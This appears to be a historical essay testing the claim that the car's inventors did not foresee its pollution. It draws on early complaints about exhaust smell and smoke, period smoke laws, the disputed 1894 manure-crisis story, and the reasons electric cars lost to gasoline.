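# Did the inventors of the car and other technologies know about their pollution?

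## What is the claim that nobody foresaw the car's pollution, and how can it be tested?

Gasoline cars went on sale in the late 1880s. Their exhaust has since become a leading cause of dirty air in cities and a large contributor to climate change, and many writers say that the people who developed the car had no idea of the harm to come. Mustafa Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and later head of Microsoft AI, makes this claim in *The Coming Wave*, a book about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. He published the same passage as an essay, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution*. He writes that the creators of the combustion engine and the jet engine "had no thought of melting the ice caps". He adds that early enthusiasts praised the car on environmental grounds, because it would rid the streets of horse dung, and that they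 "had no conception of global warming".

Suleyman lists the car alongside Edison's phonograph, Nobel's explosives, Gutenberg's press and the refrigerator chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer, and he concludes that makers soon lose control of what they make. He therefore argues for "containment", the ability to limit a technology or close it down at any stage. He says technologists should still try to predict consequences, however difficult that is. In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) thought that professional historians would find its picture of successive waves of technology simplistic, but they did not challenge the example of the car.

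In *Is Technology Our Enemy?*, Joel Mokyr (2025) makes a similar claim about the fuel. Lead additives cured engine knock (uncontrolled early ignition in the cylinder) but "eventually were found to be highly toxic", and he says much the same of asbestos and CFCs. He argues that surprises are likely because many inventions work before anyone understands why. His conclusion is nearly the opposite of Suleyman's, since he wants more technology, with better institutions to repair the damage. People who disagree about what to do next can therefore use the same claim. A World Economic Forum article, *Time to look at the unintended consequences of the cars of the future* (2019), says people welcomed the car as an environmental "savior", but it turned out to harm the environment. *Moths to the Flame* lists machines that people once feared or laughed at, then says more bluntly that nobody, whether inventor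 or opponent, had any real idea where the choices led.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated the general form of this claim in 1980. While a technology is young enough to control, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and by the time the consequences are plain, control has become slow and costly. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite this passage far more than they engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge's wording is more careful than that of the popular versions, because it allows that somebody may well have known something about the harm, but too little to act on.

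### Several claims in one

Suleyman's passage contains at least four different claims. The first is about intention: refrigerator makers "didn't aim" to harm the ozone layer, and nobody supposes that carmakers wanted to foul the air either. The second is about attention, since engine builders had "no thought" of the ice caps. The third is that early motorists had "no conception" of global warming, meaning that they lacked the idea itself. The fourth is that Alan Turing and Gordon Moore, two founders of modern computing, "could never have predicted" social media, however hard they thought about it. These claims need different evidence, because a builder might never have thought about a harm that a local chemist could easily have explained to him.

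*That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate the effects of their research, draws on the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote of *unanticipated* consequences. These are always unintended, but an *unintended* consequence may be one that everybody foresaw. The study repeats a complaint that the word "unintended" excuses people for results they could have foreseen. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* also distinguishes the *undesired* consequence, a harm that people recognise and accept. If a carmaker knew that exhaust was harmful and sold the car anyway, the pollution was undesired, and calling it unanticipated would be false.

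People also tend to conflate pollution with global warming. Suleyman's sentences about engines concern only warming, and he could be right about that even if the broader belief, that nobody foresaw dirty air, is wrong. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution* describes how writers around 1900 decried the pollution from horses. Praise for the car as a cure for horse dung doesn't show that the people who gave it thought exhaust was harmless, because they could consider a car cleaner than a horse and still consider it dirty.

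### From Benz to mass production

No single inventor's knowledge could settle whether anyone foresaw the car's pollution, because the combustion engine had many inventors. They go back to the eighteenth century, as *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) points out, and almost all of them are now obscure. Historians usually date the car from January 1886, when Karl Benz applied for a German patent on a three-wheeled vehicle with a gasoline engine. In 1888 Bertha Benz, his wife and business partner, drove one of the first cars about 106 kilometres with two of their children. Nic Raghnaill (2014), in *Locked into the car*, credits the publicity from that trip with the first sales.

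For some years afterwards cars were toys for the rich, and gasoline was only one way to power them. *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* describes three main types of engine competing at the end of the nineteenth century. Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 gasoline cars in 1899, according to figures that Nic Raghnaill takes from the historian James Flink. Gasoline therefore had less than a quarter of the market. Britain restricted all motor vehicles under laws meant for heavy steam engines until 1896, when it exempted the lighter ones.

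The number of cars then grew quickly. The United States had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and almost 500,000 in 1910. The Oldsmobile factory in Lansing, Michigan, had developed production-line methods by 1902. Henry Ford's company introduced the Model T in 1908 at $850 and put it on a moving assembly line in 1913, and the time to build one fell from 12 hours to 1 hour 33 minutes. In 1914 a Ford cost $440, while the average electric car cost $2,950. By 1923 a Model T touring car cost $298, and the Model T made up almost 55 percent of American car production. Gasoline containing tetraethyl lead, the compound that stops engine knock, first went on sale to the public that year.

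The Model T came 22 years after Benz's 1886 patent, and the moving assembly line came 27 years after it. A great many people drove, repaired, sold and walked behind gasoline cars in that time, so Ford and his engineers had far more experience with them to draw on than Benz had in 1886.

### What comes out of a gasoline engine

Gasoline is a mixture of hydrocarbons, which are compounds of hydrogen and carbon. EPA's *Automobile Emissions* (1994), a fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency, begins with an imaginary perfect engine. In it, oxygen from the air turns all the hydrogen into water and all the carbon into carbon dioxide, and the nitrogen that makes up most of the air passes through unchanged. With octane standing in for the mixture, the reaction is

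2 C₈H₁₈ + 25 O₂ → 16 CO₂ + 18 H₂O

A kilogram of octane needs about 15 kilograms of air to burn completely, and yields about 3.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Real exhaust is fairly close to this ideal. According to the US Department of Energy's FreedomCAR & Vehicle Technologies Program, it is mostly water vapour, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and leftover oxygen, with smaller quantities of other pollutants.

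Carbon monoxide forms when the fuel has too little air. Each carbon atom then picks up one oxygen atom where it needed two, and in the extreme case the reaction becomes

2 C₈H₁₈ + 17 O₂ → 16 CO + 18 H₂O

The gas is poisonous because it cuts the flow of oxygen in the blood, and a person cannot see or smell it.

Some fuel burns only partly or not at all, and leaves the engine as unburned hydrocarbons. More evaporates from the tank and the hot engine. Nitrogen oxides form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine at the high temperature and pressure inside a cylinder. Hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides then react in sunlight to make photochemical smog, which contains ozone, a gas that irritates the eyes and damages the lungs. Lead plays no part in these reactions, and was in the exhaust only because fuel makers added it to gasoline.

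Carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons come from incomplete combustion, so an engineer who wants more power from each litre of fuel has a reason to reduce them, apart from any concern about pollution. Better combustion does not remove carbon dioxide, because gasoline's carbon turns into carbon dioxide when it burns completely. The EPA wrote in 1994 that it had begun to treat carbon dioxide as a pollution concern only "in recent years".

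The harms from these substances also differ in how hard they are to discover. People can smell half-burned fuel. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so people discover it through chemical tests or when it poisons someone. Ozone forms in the open air some time after the exhaust has left the car, so someone has to work out the reaction, which tests on the engine alone would not reveal. Connecting carbon dioxide with the climate requires physics and some idea of how much fuel the world will burn. It would therefore be surprising if people had learned of all these harms at the same time.

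### Who knew, what they knew, and when

A usable test therefore has to ask about particular people, particular harms and particular dates.

The relevant people are inventors, rival builders, firms, scientists and officials, who read different things and wanted different things. A maker of steam or electric cars who complained about gasoline exhaust had a motive to exaggerate, but his complaint would still show that the trade had heard of the problem. A scientist's paper is weaker evidence of what the trade knew, because carmakers may never have read it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a paper on the ethics of technology, argues that sometimes no single agent can obtain the knowledge needed to act, because it is scattered among many. The claim that they did not know might then be true of each person, even though every piece of the answer was already in print.

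Inventors could have known the *kind* of harm, its *mechanism* or its *scale*. A mechanic who gets headaches when he runs an engine in a closed shed knows the kind. Someone who traces the headaches to carbon monoxide, and the carbon monoxide to a shortage of air in the cylinder, knows the mechanism. Neither necessarily knows the scale, because a single car generally emits little, as the EPA fact sheet notes, and the trouble comes from millions of cars together.

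The most plausible version of the claim is that nobody foresaw how many cars there would be, but the evidence for it is mixed. Nic Raghnaill holds that most people at the end of the nineteenth century did not predict the car's rise. But Flink, in *Early Implementation in America*, a chapter of his book *The Car Culture* (1975), found that by 1903, when Ford founded his company, people commonly believed that cars would soon replace horses, and that Ford could have picked up the idea of a car for the masses from the newspapers and magazines of the day. Both can be right if opinion shifted within a few years. Also, replacing every horse with a car would have produced much less traffic than actually came.

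The dates fall into three periods: before the invention, between the invention and mass production, and after mass production began. Something engineers learned in 1900 doesn't count against Benz in 1886, but it may count against the people who built for a mass market in 1908. Later decisions should be judged by what people knew when they were made. Cars were everywhere by 1923, but leaded gasoline was new, so the evidence that matters for lead is what people knew by that year.

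An exchange in the British Parliament shows how the test works. Hansard (1906), the official record of debates, records that on 15 May 1906 a member for a Cheshire seat asked about the damage farmers suffered from dust when motor cars passed along dry country roads. John Burns, the minister responsible for local government, replied that local bodies in Cheshire and elsewhere were sending him resolutions about this "vexatious and damaging nuisance", and that he would forward them to a Royal Commission. Burns, like the councils and farmers, knew the kind of harm and its cause, and he also knew that it reached well beyond one county. This was twenty years after Benz's patent and two years before the Model T. His reply was about dust, however, and is not evidence of what he thought about exhaust.

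### Statements, inferences and silence

Andreas Malm's *The Origins of Fossil Capital* (2013), a history of steam power in the British cotton industry, contains both an inference about what people knew and written evidence of it. Malm writes that a Lancashire mill owner who bought a steam engine in the mid-nineteenth century did not "in all likelihood" connect it with Arctic sea ice. This inference is probably sound, and he marks it as one. He then quotes a treatise on machinery from the 1830s by Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer. Babbage wrote that steam power was constantly adding carbonic acid (carbon dioxide) and other "gases noxious to animal life" to the atmosphere, and that nobody yet understood well enough how nature disposed of them.

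A single dated sentence like Babbage's is enough to refute the claim that nobody foresaw a technology's pollution. Inferences about mill owners cannot prove the claim, because it covers everyone then alive. Saying that people must have known because they could smell the pollution is also an inference, and it deserves no more trust than saying that the idea cannot have occurred to them.

Silence is usually even weaker evidence. It counts as evidence of ignorance only to the extent that someone who knew of a harm would have mentioned it in papers that survive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car builder who knew of some harm would have left it out of his papers nine times in ten, while one who did not know would always have left it out. Finding no mention then multiplies the odds that he was ignorant by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so a historian who began at even odds ends at 53 percent. If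 a builder who knew would instead have mentioned the harm nine times in ten, the same silence multiplies the odds by ten, and the historian ends at 91 percent. Benz's patent is close to the first case, because he had to describe how his vehicle worked and had no reason to discuss its effect on the air. A manual on industrial poisons that left out engine exhaust would be closer to the second.

Documents can also mislead, usually because readers see more in them than the writer meant. A reader who knows about global warming will tend to find a warning of it in Babbage. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once it has happened. Babbage was worried about gases that harm animals, and he wrote more than half a century before Svante Arrhenius first calculated how far extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. His sentence shows that he knew engines were changing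 the air, but not that he foresaw a warmer planet.

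## What did car builders and engineers say about exhaust before 1914?

By 1895 engineers already saw the lack of smell as an advantage of electric cars. That year P. C. Engelmeyer wrote in an article on French motor vehicles for *Dinglers Polytechnisches Journal*, a German engineering periodical, that a battery car was always ready for work, could stop as often as its driver liked, and ran without shaking, noise, steam or smell. *Von der Weltneuheit zur Innovations-Komponente?* (Funk, 2014), a paper on one of Ferdinand Porsche's first cars, quotes him. The steam came from steam cars, and the smell came at least partly from gasoline cars. Over the next fifteen years people in the motor trade, including some who sold gasoline cars, continued to complain of smell and smoke.

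### Two makers of electric cars

Pedro Salom, who built the Electrobat electric car with Henry Morris and showed it on the streets of Philadelphia in 1894, complained more forcefully. He wrote that all the gasoline engines they had seen belched out "a continuous stream of partially unconsumed hydrocarbons", a thin smoke with "a highly noxious odor". He asked readers to imagine thousands of such vehicles in the streets, each sending up its column of smell, and to consider whether such a system could ever be generally useful. *Does Mourning Become the Electric?* (2006), a history of early electric cars, quotes the passage without a date or source. Other writers trace it to the 1896 *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, a Philadelphia engineering periodical.

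Salom also had a rough idea of the mechanism, since gasoline and lubricating oil are both hydrocarbons and both make smoke when they burn badly. In 1896 he was already considering the effect of thousands of gasoline cars in the streets, though the whole United States still had fewer than 10,000 motor vehicles in 1900. His forecast eventually proved far too low.

In this passage, Salom was objecting to a stink, although the hydrocarbons he mentioned later proved to be an ingredient of photochemical smog. He did not write that anyone would fall ill, unless "noxious" implies it, and people also used that word for smells that were merely disgusting.

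Salom had good reason to make gasoline sound bad. In November 1895 he and Morris entered the Electrobat in a race from Chicago to Evanston and back, about 54 miles over snowy roads. After 11 miles they doubted that their car could finish, and a gasoline car built by the Duryea brothers won. Three Benz cars also took part, so Salom had probably seen some of the best gasoline cars then running in America. He and Morris went on to start an electric cab company in New York, whose fleet grew from a dozen cars in 1897 to more than a hundred in 1899, according to National Geographic's *The forgotten history of New York’s first electric taxi fleet*. The financiers who took over the business planned for 12,000 vehicles. They never got near that number, but their plan suggests that by the end of the 1890s it was ordinary for a business to project thousands of motor vehicles.

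Ludwig Lohner's complaint is harder to date and to trust. Lohner made luxury carriages in Vienna and hired the young Porsche to develop his electric motors. According to Secret Classics' *120 Years of Lohner-Porsche*, he saw the future in electric cars because the air was "mercilessly spoiled by the large number of gasoline engines". Zwischengas' *Der erste Porsche* reports the same remark as a worry that the air *would be* spoiled. Neither article gives a date or an original source for the remark. For the 1890s, a prediction is more plausible than an observation. *Elektromobilzeit* (Köppen, 1990), a historian's account, notes that when Lohner decided to go into cars in 1896, there was a market for them in France but not yet in Austria-Hungary, so Vienna cannot have had many gasoline cars.

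Clean air is unlikely to have been Lohner's main motive, because by Köppen's account he next spent three years looking for a gasoline or diesel engine. Lohner needed a new product because protectionist trade policy had cut his carriage exports. In June 1896 he visited Gottlieb Daimler in Germany and Daimler's licensees in France, and judged Daimler's gasoline engines the most mature available. He tried to get a licence in 1897 and failed. He then bought a French gasoline engine, finished a car with it that December, and promoted a project for a diesel car engine, which collapsed in May 1898. The French engine overheated, and the makers of all the well-regarded engines had already licensed them to other firms. In the summer of 1899 he gave up gasoline because of trouble with engines and gearboxes.

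Lohner still considered smell, because it mattered to his customers. Funk, who draws on Köppen's earlier study of Lohner's papers, writes that he promoted the electric town car for market reasons, not ecological ones. Power Systems Design's *Porsche's first car was literally electrifying* (2014), an article about a surviving 1898 car, suggests one of those reasons: Lohner expected electric cars to sell because the public would more readily accept a vehicle with little noise and few fumes. According to Zwischengas' *The first Porsche*, he had noticed how much hostility gasoline cars met with. *The first Porsche was electric*, by the Austrian car museum fahr(T)raum, puts his difficulty in getting gasoline engines first and mentions dirty air and noise as a further reason. Köppen records one practical result: in 1900, Lohner and Porsche began experimenting with a hybrid car that could cross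 towns on electric power without annoying people with its noise or smell.

Lohner probably knew about the smell and saw that he could use it to sell electric cars. The story that he turned to electricity to keep the air clean suits a company that now sells electric cars, so it deserves as much suspicion as a salesman's remarks from the 1890s.

### Witnesses with gasoline cars to sell

H. Ward Leonard's company in Bronxville, New York, sold a two-cylinder gasoline car called the Knickerbocker and an electric car under the company's own name. In a 1902 paper for the Long Island Automobile Club, summarised in Simanaitis's *Propulsion Fight*, Leonard ranked gasoline, steam and electric cars on nine counts. He put gasoline first for safety, reliability, speed, depreciation and economy, and second for hill climbing, appearance and price. He put it last only for noise and smell, behind electric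 cars and then steam cars. He wrote of the "bad smell" of unburned gasoline.

This is better evidence than Salom's, because Leonard was admitting a fault in a type of car he made himself. He also made electric cars, and wrote that they smelled while their batteries were charging and that "the public knows very little about this". He noticed that Americans talked about noise and smell much more than people abroad did, and attributed this to steam and electric cars having come first in America and being more common there. Someone who had only known gasoline cars could easily assume that all motor cars smelled.

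Leonard did not think smell mattered much. He put noise and smell at the end of his list, which Simanaitis describes as in order of priority. He knew that gasoline cars smelled worst, but he preferred them on most other counts.

His admission helps answer the objection that Salom and Lohner were running down a competitor's product. They were, and others who promoted electric cars had a commercial interest too. Funk notes that the keenest supporters in Germany included electrical manufacturers and power companies. But freedom from smell would have been a useless selling point if people in the street had not already disliked the smell, and anyone could check the claim by standing behind a gasoline car. Their commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt their statements of degree, such as Lohner's "mercilessly" or Salom's assertion that every gasoline engine he had seen smoked continuously.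 Salom's interest may even have helped him recognize the problem of scale, because he had far more reason than a seller of gasoline cars to think about how thousands of them would smell together.

Benz, Daimler, the Duryea brothers and Ford are not among these complainants. In his 1922 autobiography, *My Life and Work*, Ford recalled that people in Detroit had considered his first car a nuisance because it made a racket, frightened horses and blocked traffic, but he didn't mention smell. The men's silence proves little, since none of them had anything to gain by publicizing the smell of his cars, and they may have discussed it often in their workshops. By the time Ford launched the Model T in 1908, another manufacturer had told a motor club that gasoline cars ranked last for smell, and a New Zealand magazine had printed instructions for curing the smoke. Ford had very likely heard of at least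 one of these problems, but this is an inference that no document of his confirms.

Car engineers were discussing exhaust among themselves by 1910. That year, Howe (1910) gave the Society of Automobile Engineers a three-page paper, *Smoky and Ill-Smelling Exhausts*. The society had begun in 1905, with Ford among its first officers. By 1910 most cars on American roads ran on gasoline, so the society's engineers had a professional interest in exhaust. Howe's title shows that people other than the makers of electric cars had noticed a problem.

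### Oil in the cylinder

Engineers of the time blamed exhaust smoke mainly on lubricating oil. A piston needs a film of oil between itself and the cylinder wall. If too much oil collects there, some gets past the piston into the space where the fuel burns. It burns badly and leaves through the exhaust pipe as smoke. *The Smoky Exhaust Nuisance* (1906), an article in the New Zealand magazine *Progress*, blames the smoke entirely on "superfluity of lubricating oil in the cylinders" and calls it a serious annoyance to road users in town and country.

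How much oil reached the cylinder depended on the oiling system. In the simplest, splash lubrication, the crank dipped into a bath of oil at the bottom of the engine and splashed it around. The owner had to keep the bath at the right level and adjust how fast fresh oil ran in. Gravity-fed systems needed a new setting when the weather changed, because warm oil is thinner and runs faster. A forced feed solved these problems by delivering the right amount of oil to the cylinders at regular intervals. In 	its advice to owners, *Progress* assured them that once they had adjusted the forced feed so that the car ran without smoke, they had nothing more to fear.

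*Engineering News*, an American weekly, gave the same explanation in an October 1910 editorial, which Progress' *The Smoking Auto* (1911) reprinted. The editors added that some smoke was hard to avoid because a new engine might need extra oil until wear had loosened it. They expected owners to largely solve the problem themselves, since burning oil cost money and covered the piston rings and spark plugs with soot. For that reason, they wrote, only a small percentage of cars smoked badly.

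A small percentage of smoking cars was less reassuring than it sounded, because the number of cars was growing so fast. If one car in twenty smoked badly, to use an invented figure, the half-million American motor vehicles of 1910 would have included about 25,000 smoking cars, three times the country's total number of motor vehicles in 1900. The editors were considering the single car and its owner, and at that level they were right.

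The oil explanation was also right about most of the visible smoke, and mechanics today still suspect burning oil when a car trails blue smoke. But it explained only part of the exhaust. Salom had written about hydrocarbons in general, and Leonard about unburned gasoline. Adjusting the oil feed cannot stop an engine from emitting unburned gasoline when its mixture contains too much fuel for the air, or from emitting carbon monoxide, which also comes from the fuel.

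Progress nevertheless held that with proper lubrication the exhaust "should be unobjectionable", except possibly when the engine first started. It told owners to start the engine in the garage and let any oil that had settled in the exhaust passages escape before they drove out. This was a sensible way to clear the oil, but it was very dangerous because carbon monoxide could build up in the garage.

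Blaming the oil also made smoke largely the driver's fault. The same writer saw no excuse for anyone who regularly let his car smoke. Manufacturers could fit better oiling systems, and the writer advised against exhaust pipes that blew the gases straight out behind the car, but in the meantime preventing smoke was a matter of upkeep. Somebody in France had invented a smoke filter for cars by 1910, although Progress supposed it had not yet crossed the Atlantic.

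### Smoke rules in Britain and New York

British lawmakers regulated smoke from cars before most of the public had seen one. The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 exempted light motor vehicles only if they were built to emit no smoke or visible vapour, except from a temporary or accidental cause. The Motor Car Act of 1903 kept this requirement in its definition of a motor car, so a vehicle that routinely smoked did not legally count as one.

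The wording of the 1896 Act was based more on steam engines than on gasoline cars. Earlier Acts had required steam engines on the road to consume their own smoke, and "visible vapour" describes steam well. The 1896 Act applied the duty to how the vehicle was built, whereas *Progress* later put much of it on the driver. The Act also covered only visible emissions, so a car could smell as bad as Salom said and still be legal. Nor did it cover dust, the subject of the complaints that John Burns passed to the Royal Commission on Motor Cars in 1906.

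In 1910 New York City's Board of Health banned car smoke specifically, in an amendment to the Sanitary Code, the city's health regulations. Three months after the amendment took effect, a committee of the National Highways Protective Society appealed to the health commission. According to the *Engineering News* editorial in Progress, the appeal showed that the authorities had not arrested or convicted a single driver in that time. The editors also mentioned an allegation that the smoke was as frequent and as thick as before.

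The editors didn't explain the lack of arrests, but enforcement may have been difficult. An officer had to notice the smoke, stop a moving car and convince a court that it had smoked too much, and the driver could reply that his engine was new. If the editors were right that few cars smoked badly, there were also few offenders to catch. But that would not explain why there were no arrests at all, since the editors also wrote that smoking cars were a familiar sight on the streets.

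The editors accepted that automobile smoke was disagreeable but doubted that it was a medical matter. They concluded by leaving readers to decide what the smoke had to do with public health and why health officials should regulate it.

### Why exhaust counted as a nuisance

Many Americans would have shared that doubt. In *Auto Mania* (2007), a history of the car and the environment, Tom McCarthy explains that Americans in the first years of the century were seriously confronting industrial smoke for the first time, and saw car exhaust as part of the same "smoke nuisance". A nuisance meant a sight, sound or smell that offended the senses. Some kinds of smoke might also harm people's health, but nobody was sure which. Even so, Anglo-American common law let people act against a nuisance without showing that it threatened health.

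Because the law of nuisance did not require a claim about health, a city could in principle act against exhaust without waiting for medical research. But this also meant that people who disliked exhaust did not need to find out whether it was poisonous. Their complaint remained about comfort, and officials could weigh it against the convenience and pleasure of motorists. McCarthy notes that in practice the law worked only if lawmakers and judges did not regard the nuisance as necessary for progress. New York put its rule in a *sanitary* code, which implied that exhaust affected health, and *Engineering News* questioned that claim.

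Cars also fitted the old idea of a smoke nuisance badly. A factory chimney stayed in one place, had one owner and annoyed the same neighbours every day, so they knew whom to sue. A car on a public road was soon out of sight, and it was one of many, each with a different owner and responsible for only a little of the smoke. McCarthy adds that most motoring, apart from taxis and hired cars, was for recreation. A rule against exhaust would therefore have fallen on private people enjoying themselves, many of them rich, although they could not argue, as a factory owner could, that their smoke came with jobs.

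Some doctors recommended motoring for many ailments, including baldness and dandruff, and McCarthy found one English physician who argued that exhaust was an excellent disinfectant because it would act on bacteria in the air. McCarthy calls such views outlandish and treats them as a minor part of the discussion. But they show that an educated man could believe exhaust was good for people at a time when chemists already knew how carbon monoxide forms.

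People who feared that cars would kill them were usually thinking of collisions. McCarthy describes the number of people killed by cars as the early car's biggest public health problem and the main cause of hostility towards car owners. Electric cars had no exhaust but could still run people over. *Does Mourning Become the Electric?* relates that on 13 September 1899 an electric cab hit Henry Bliss as he stepped off a New York streetcar, and that he was dead by the time he reached hospital. The cab belonged to the Electric Vehicle Company, the successor to the firm that Salom and Morris had founded.

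## Was the gasoline car chosen as the cleaner option?

People who hoped that cars would clean up the streets were responding to a real problem with horses. Joel Tarr estimates in American Heritage that American cities held between three and three and a half million horses in 1900. Sanitary experts of the time estimated that a city horse produced 15 to 30 pounds of manure a day, with an average of about 22. In 1907, Milwaukee's 12,500 horses produced 133 tons of manure a day, or roughly three quarters of a pound for each of the city's 350,000 residents. Rain turned the manure to slurry, and in dry weather hooves and wheels ground it into dust that blew into people's faces and homes. Many horses also died at work. New York City removed 15,000 horse carcasses from its streets in 1880, and as late as 1912 Chicago removed nearly 10,000.

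There were medical reasons for wanting the horses gone. Flies bred in manure and carried typhoid and other diseases. In the late 1890s, insurance actuaries found more infectious disease among livery stable workers and people who lived near stables than among the general public.

Some writers did recommend the car as a cleaner replacement for the horse. *Scientific American* wrote that the motor vehicle left no litter and was "always noiseless or nearly so", and that public health would benefit enormously once the horse had gone. Tarr finds the remark about noise hard to understand because early engines were loud. It makes more sense if the writer meant electric cars, which were also called "motor vehicles".

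Harold Bolce, a good example of the enthusiasts Suleyman describes, went further in *Appleton's Magazine* in 1908. He blamed horse manure for most of the dust-borne diseases that, by his count, killed 20,000 New Yorkers a year. He assigned a monetary value to those lives, added the cost of hospitals, street cleaning, slow deliveries and traffic jams, and concluded that failing to ban horses was costing the city about $100 million. According to Tarr, Bolce attributed all these costs to horses and included nothing for what the cars and trucks replacing them might do to the air.

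### The manure crisis of 1894

A better-known story has much less evidence behind it. According to Access Magazine, a transport magazine, the London *Times* estimated in 1894 that every street in the city would be under nine feet of manure by 1950. In many versions, an urban planning conference in New York in 1898 also broke up early because the delegates could see no solution.

The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a web page by an amateur researcher, traces the story to an essay that the historian Stephen Davies wrote for the Foundation for Economic Education in 2004. Davies gave no author for the *Times* article and no date beyond the year. The researcher found many nineteenth-century complaints about manure but no mention of a panic before Davies's essay. A planning meeting seems to have taken place in 1898, but nobody has produced minutes showing that it ended in despair.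 Cassandra's Legacy's *The Impossible Battle against Fake News* (2018) calls the forecast pure invention, and *The Times* disowned it the same year. 99% Invisible has added a note to *The Big Crapple*, its article on New York's manure, saying that an earlier version repeated the story and that some of its details proved unsubstantiated.

The forecast's absence from the *Times* archive is fairly strong evidence that the paper never printed it, because anyone can search the archive and many people have had a reason to look for such a quotable prediction. Without the panic, there is no sign that cities turned to the gasoline car in desperation. They had a dirty, long-standing problem and were already dealing with it in other ways.

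### How much the hope of clean streets mattered

The main alternative to horses was the electric streetcar. In 1892 Carroll Wright, the US Commissioner of Labor, argued in *Popular Science Monthly* that the foul air from so many animals was reason enough to remove them from the streets. Tarr quotes him, but Wright was recommending electric streetcars, at a time when hardly any American had seen a gasoline car. Nautilus' *Did Cars Save Our Cities From Horses?* (2013) draws on the historians Martin Melosi, Peter Norton and Christopher Wells to argue that streetcars and better sanitation deserve much of the credit usually given to the car. According to the article, most city people of the time saw cars as dangerous intruders on streets where children played.

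Historians disagree about how much the health argument helped the car. Tarr describes magazines full of articles praising cars and trucks and criticizing the horse, and he thinks the medical case was at least as convincing as the economic one. McCarthy finds that before 1910 the hope of better health was only "a minor strand" in what people said about cars. He also finds that people still noticed the exhaust and the number of people cars killed, despite the prospect of streets without manure.

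Tarr and McCarthy may be describing different arguments. Tarr wrote about the horse, and he collected the writings of people who wanted to get rid of it, several of them health officials. McCarthy followed the debate about the car, in which manure was only one issue alongside speed, cost, danger and class resentment. Even the car trade's own forecasts were often about other things. Automobile and American Life's *The Social Consequences of Early 20th Century Automobility* (2023) quotes a March 1896 article from *Horseless Age* that predicted cars would make suburbs easier to reach, bring trade to country hotels and further hurt the business of raising horses.

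McCarthy's conclusion is more useful for testing the popular claim, because disgust at manure was a reason to prefer any motor vehicle to a horse, but not to prefer gasoline to electricity. An electric cab removed just as much manure as a gasoline one and left no exhaust in the street.

### Steam, electricity and gasoline

Americans who bought a car around 1900 had a choice of power source. By Flink's figures, 40 percent of the cars sold in 1899 were steam, 38 percent electric and 22 percent gasoline. Indie Auto's *Electric cars once more popular than gas powered* (2019) quotes a *Washington Post* article that gives the same percentages for all cars in the United States in 1901. These are probably the same data with a later date, so they should not be treated as independent confirmation.

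Steam cars produced exhaust too, because most of them burned gasoline or kerosene to heat their boilers. They burned it in an open flame, however, where it is easier to give the fuel enough air than in an engine's cylinders. Electric cars had no exhaust, but much of their electricity came from power stations that burned coal.

Gasoline cars then quickly took over the market. Robert Ebert, an economist writing in the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2017), takes the later figures from the US census of manufactures. Electric cars made up 6.57 percent of American car production in 1904, 4.4 percent in 1914, and less than 0.2 percent by the end of the First World War. Electric car sales rose for much of that time, peaking in about 1914, but gasoline car sales grew far faster.

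Electric cars had lost most of their market share by 1904, before the Model T appeared in 1908 and the self-starter, which spared drivers the hand crank, reached production cars in 1912. IEEE History Center's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* gives a common explanation for gasoline's dominance from the 1910s, attributing it to the appeal of touring, the self-starter, and Ford's cheap mass production. The last two may have completed the electric car's decline, but they came too late to explain why it fell behind.

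### Why electric cars lost

Ebert's own explanation is that electric cars were slow and hard to charge. A good one went about 25 miles an hour, while cheap gasoline cars could go two or three times as fast. Electric cars also needed direct current, but power companies had settled on alternating current, so owners needed a rectifier to convert it. In 1910 manufacturers were fitting at least eight kinds of charging plug. Many owners found charging at home so troublesome that they left it to professionals, if they could find any nearby.

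In *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000), the historian David Kirsch puts much of the blame on the companies involved. Power companies could have sold otherwise unsellable electricity to people charging their cars overnight, but they were slow to recognize this and founded an association to promote electric vehicles only around 1910. Ebert reports that Kirsch thinks a stronger market for electric cars might have survived if the power companies and electric carmakers had begun to cooperate ten years earlier.

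Gijs Mom, a Dutch historian of technology, doubts that any single cause explains the early electric car's failure. In *Das ,Scheitern‘ des frühen Elektromobils (1895-1925)* (1997), he argues that the explanation must differ by period, place, type of vehicle and use, and must include the gasoline car and the culture around it. Delivery vans show why the type of vehicle matters. They followed regular routes and returned to the same depot at night, so a short range mattered little, and electric trucks still made up 11 percent of American commercial vehicle production in 1909. By 1919 their share had fallen below 1 percent, which Kirsch links to cheap gasoline, especially during the war.

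Gasoline cars also adopted some of the electric car's advantages. In 1913 the trade magazine *Electric Vehicles* remarked that gasoline cars now contained "more distinctly electrical contrivances than any genuine electric vehicle ever designed".

### If the grid had come earlier

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*, tested statistically how much charging mattered. They assembled a database of more than 36,000 passenger car models that American firms made between 1895 and 1942, and matched it with local information on roads, gasoline and electricity to model how manufacturers chose between the technologies. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties that had got electricity early and were adding generating capacity fast. Paved roads helped too, because heavy batteries made electric cars drive badly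 on rough roads.

Taalbi and Nielsen then used the model to ask what would have happened if electricity had spread sooner. They gave the America of 1902 the level of electrification it actually reached in 1917 or in 1922, and in both cases the balance shifted towards electric cars, most clearly in the big cities (Anthropocene, *Q*, 2021). With the 1922 level, electric cars might have reached 68 to 79 percent of the market, and carbon dioxide emissions per car could have fallen by 60 percent, according to the economic historian Gerben Bakker in *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021). In their Scientific American essay, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen consider a divided system the most plausible outcome, with electric cars in the cities and gasoline cars for touring and the countryside.

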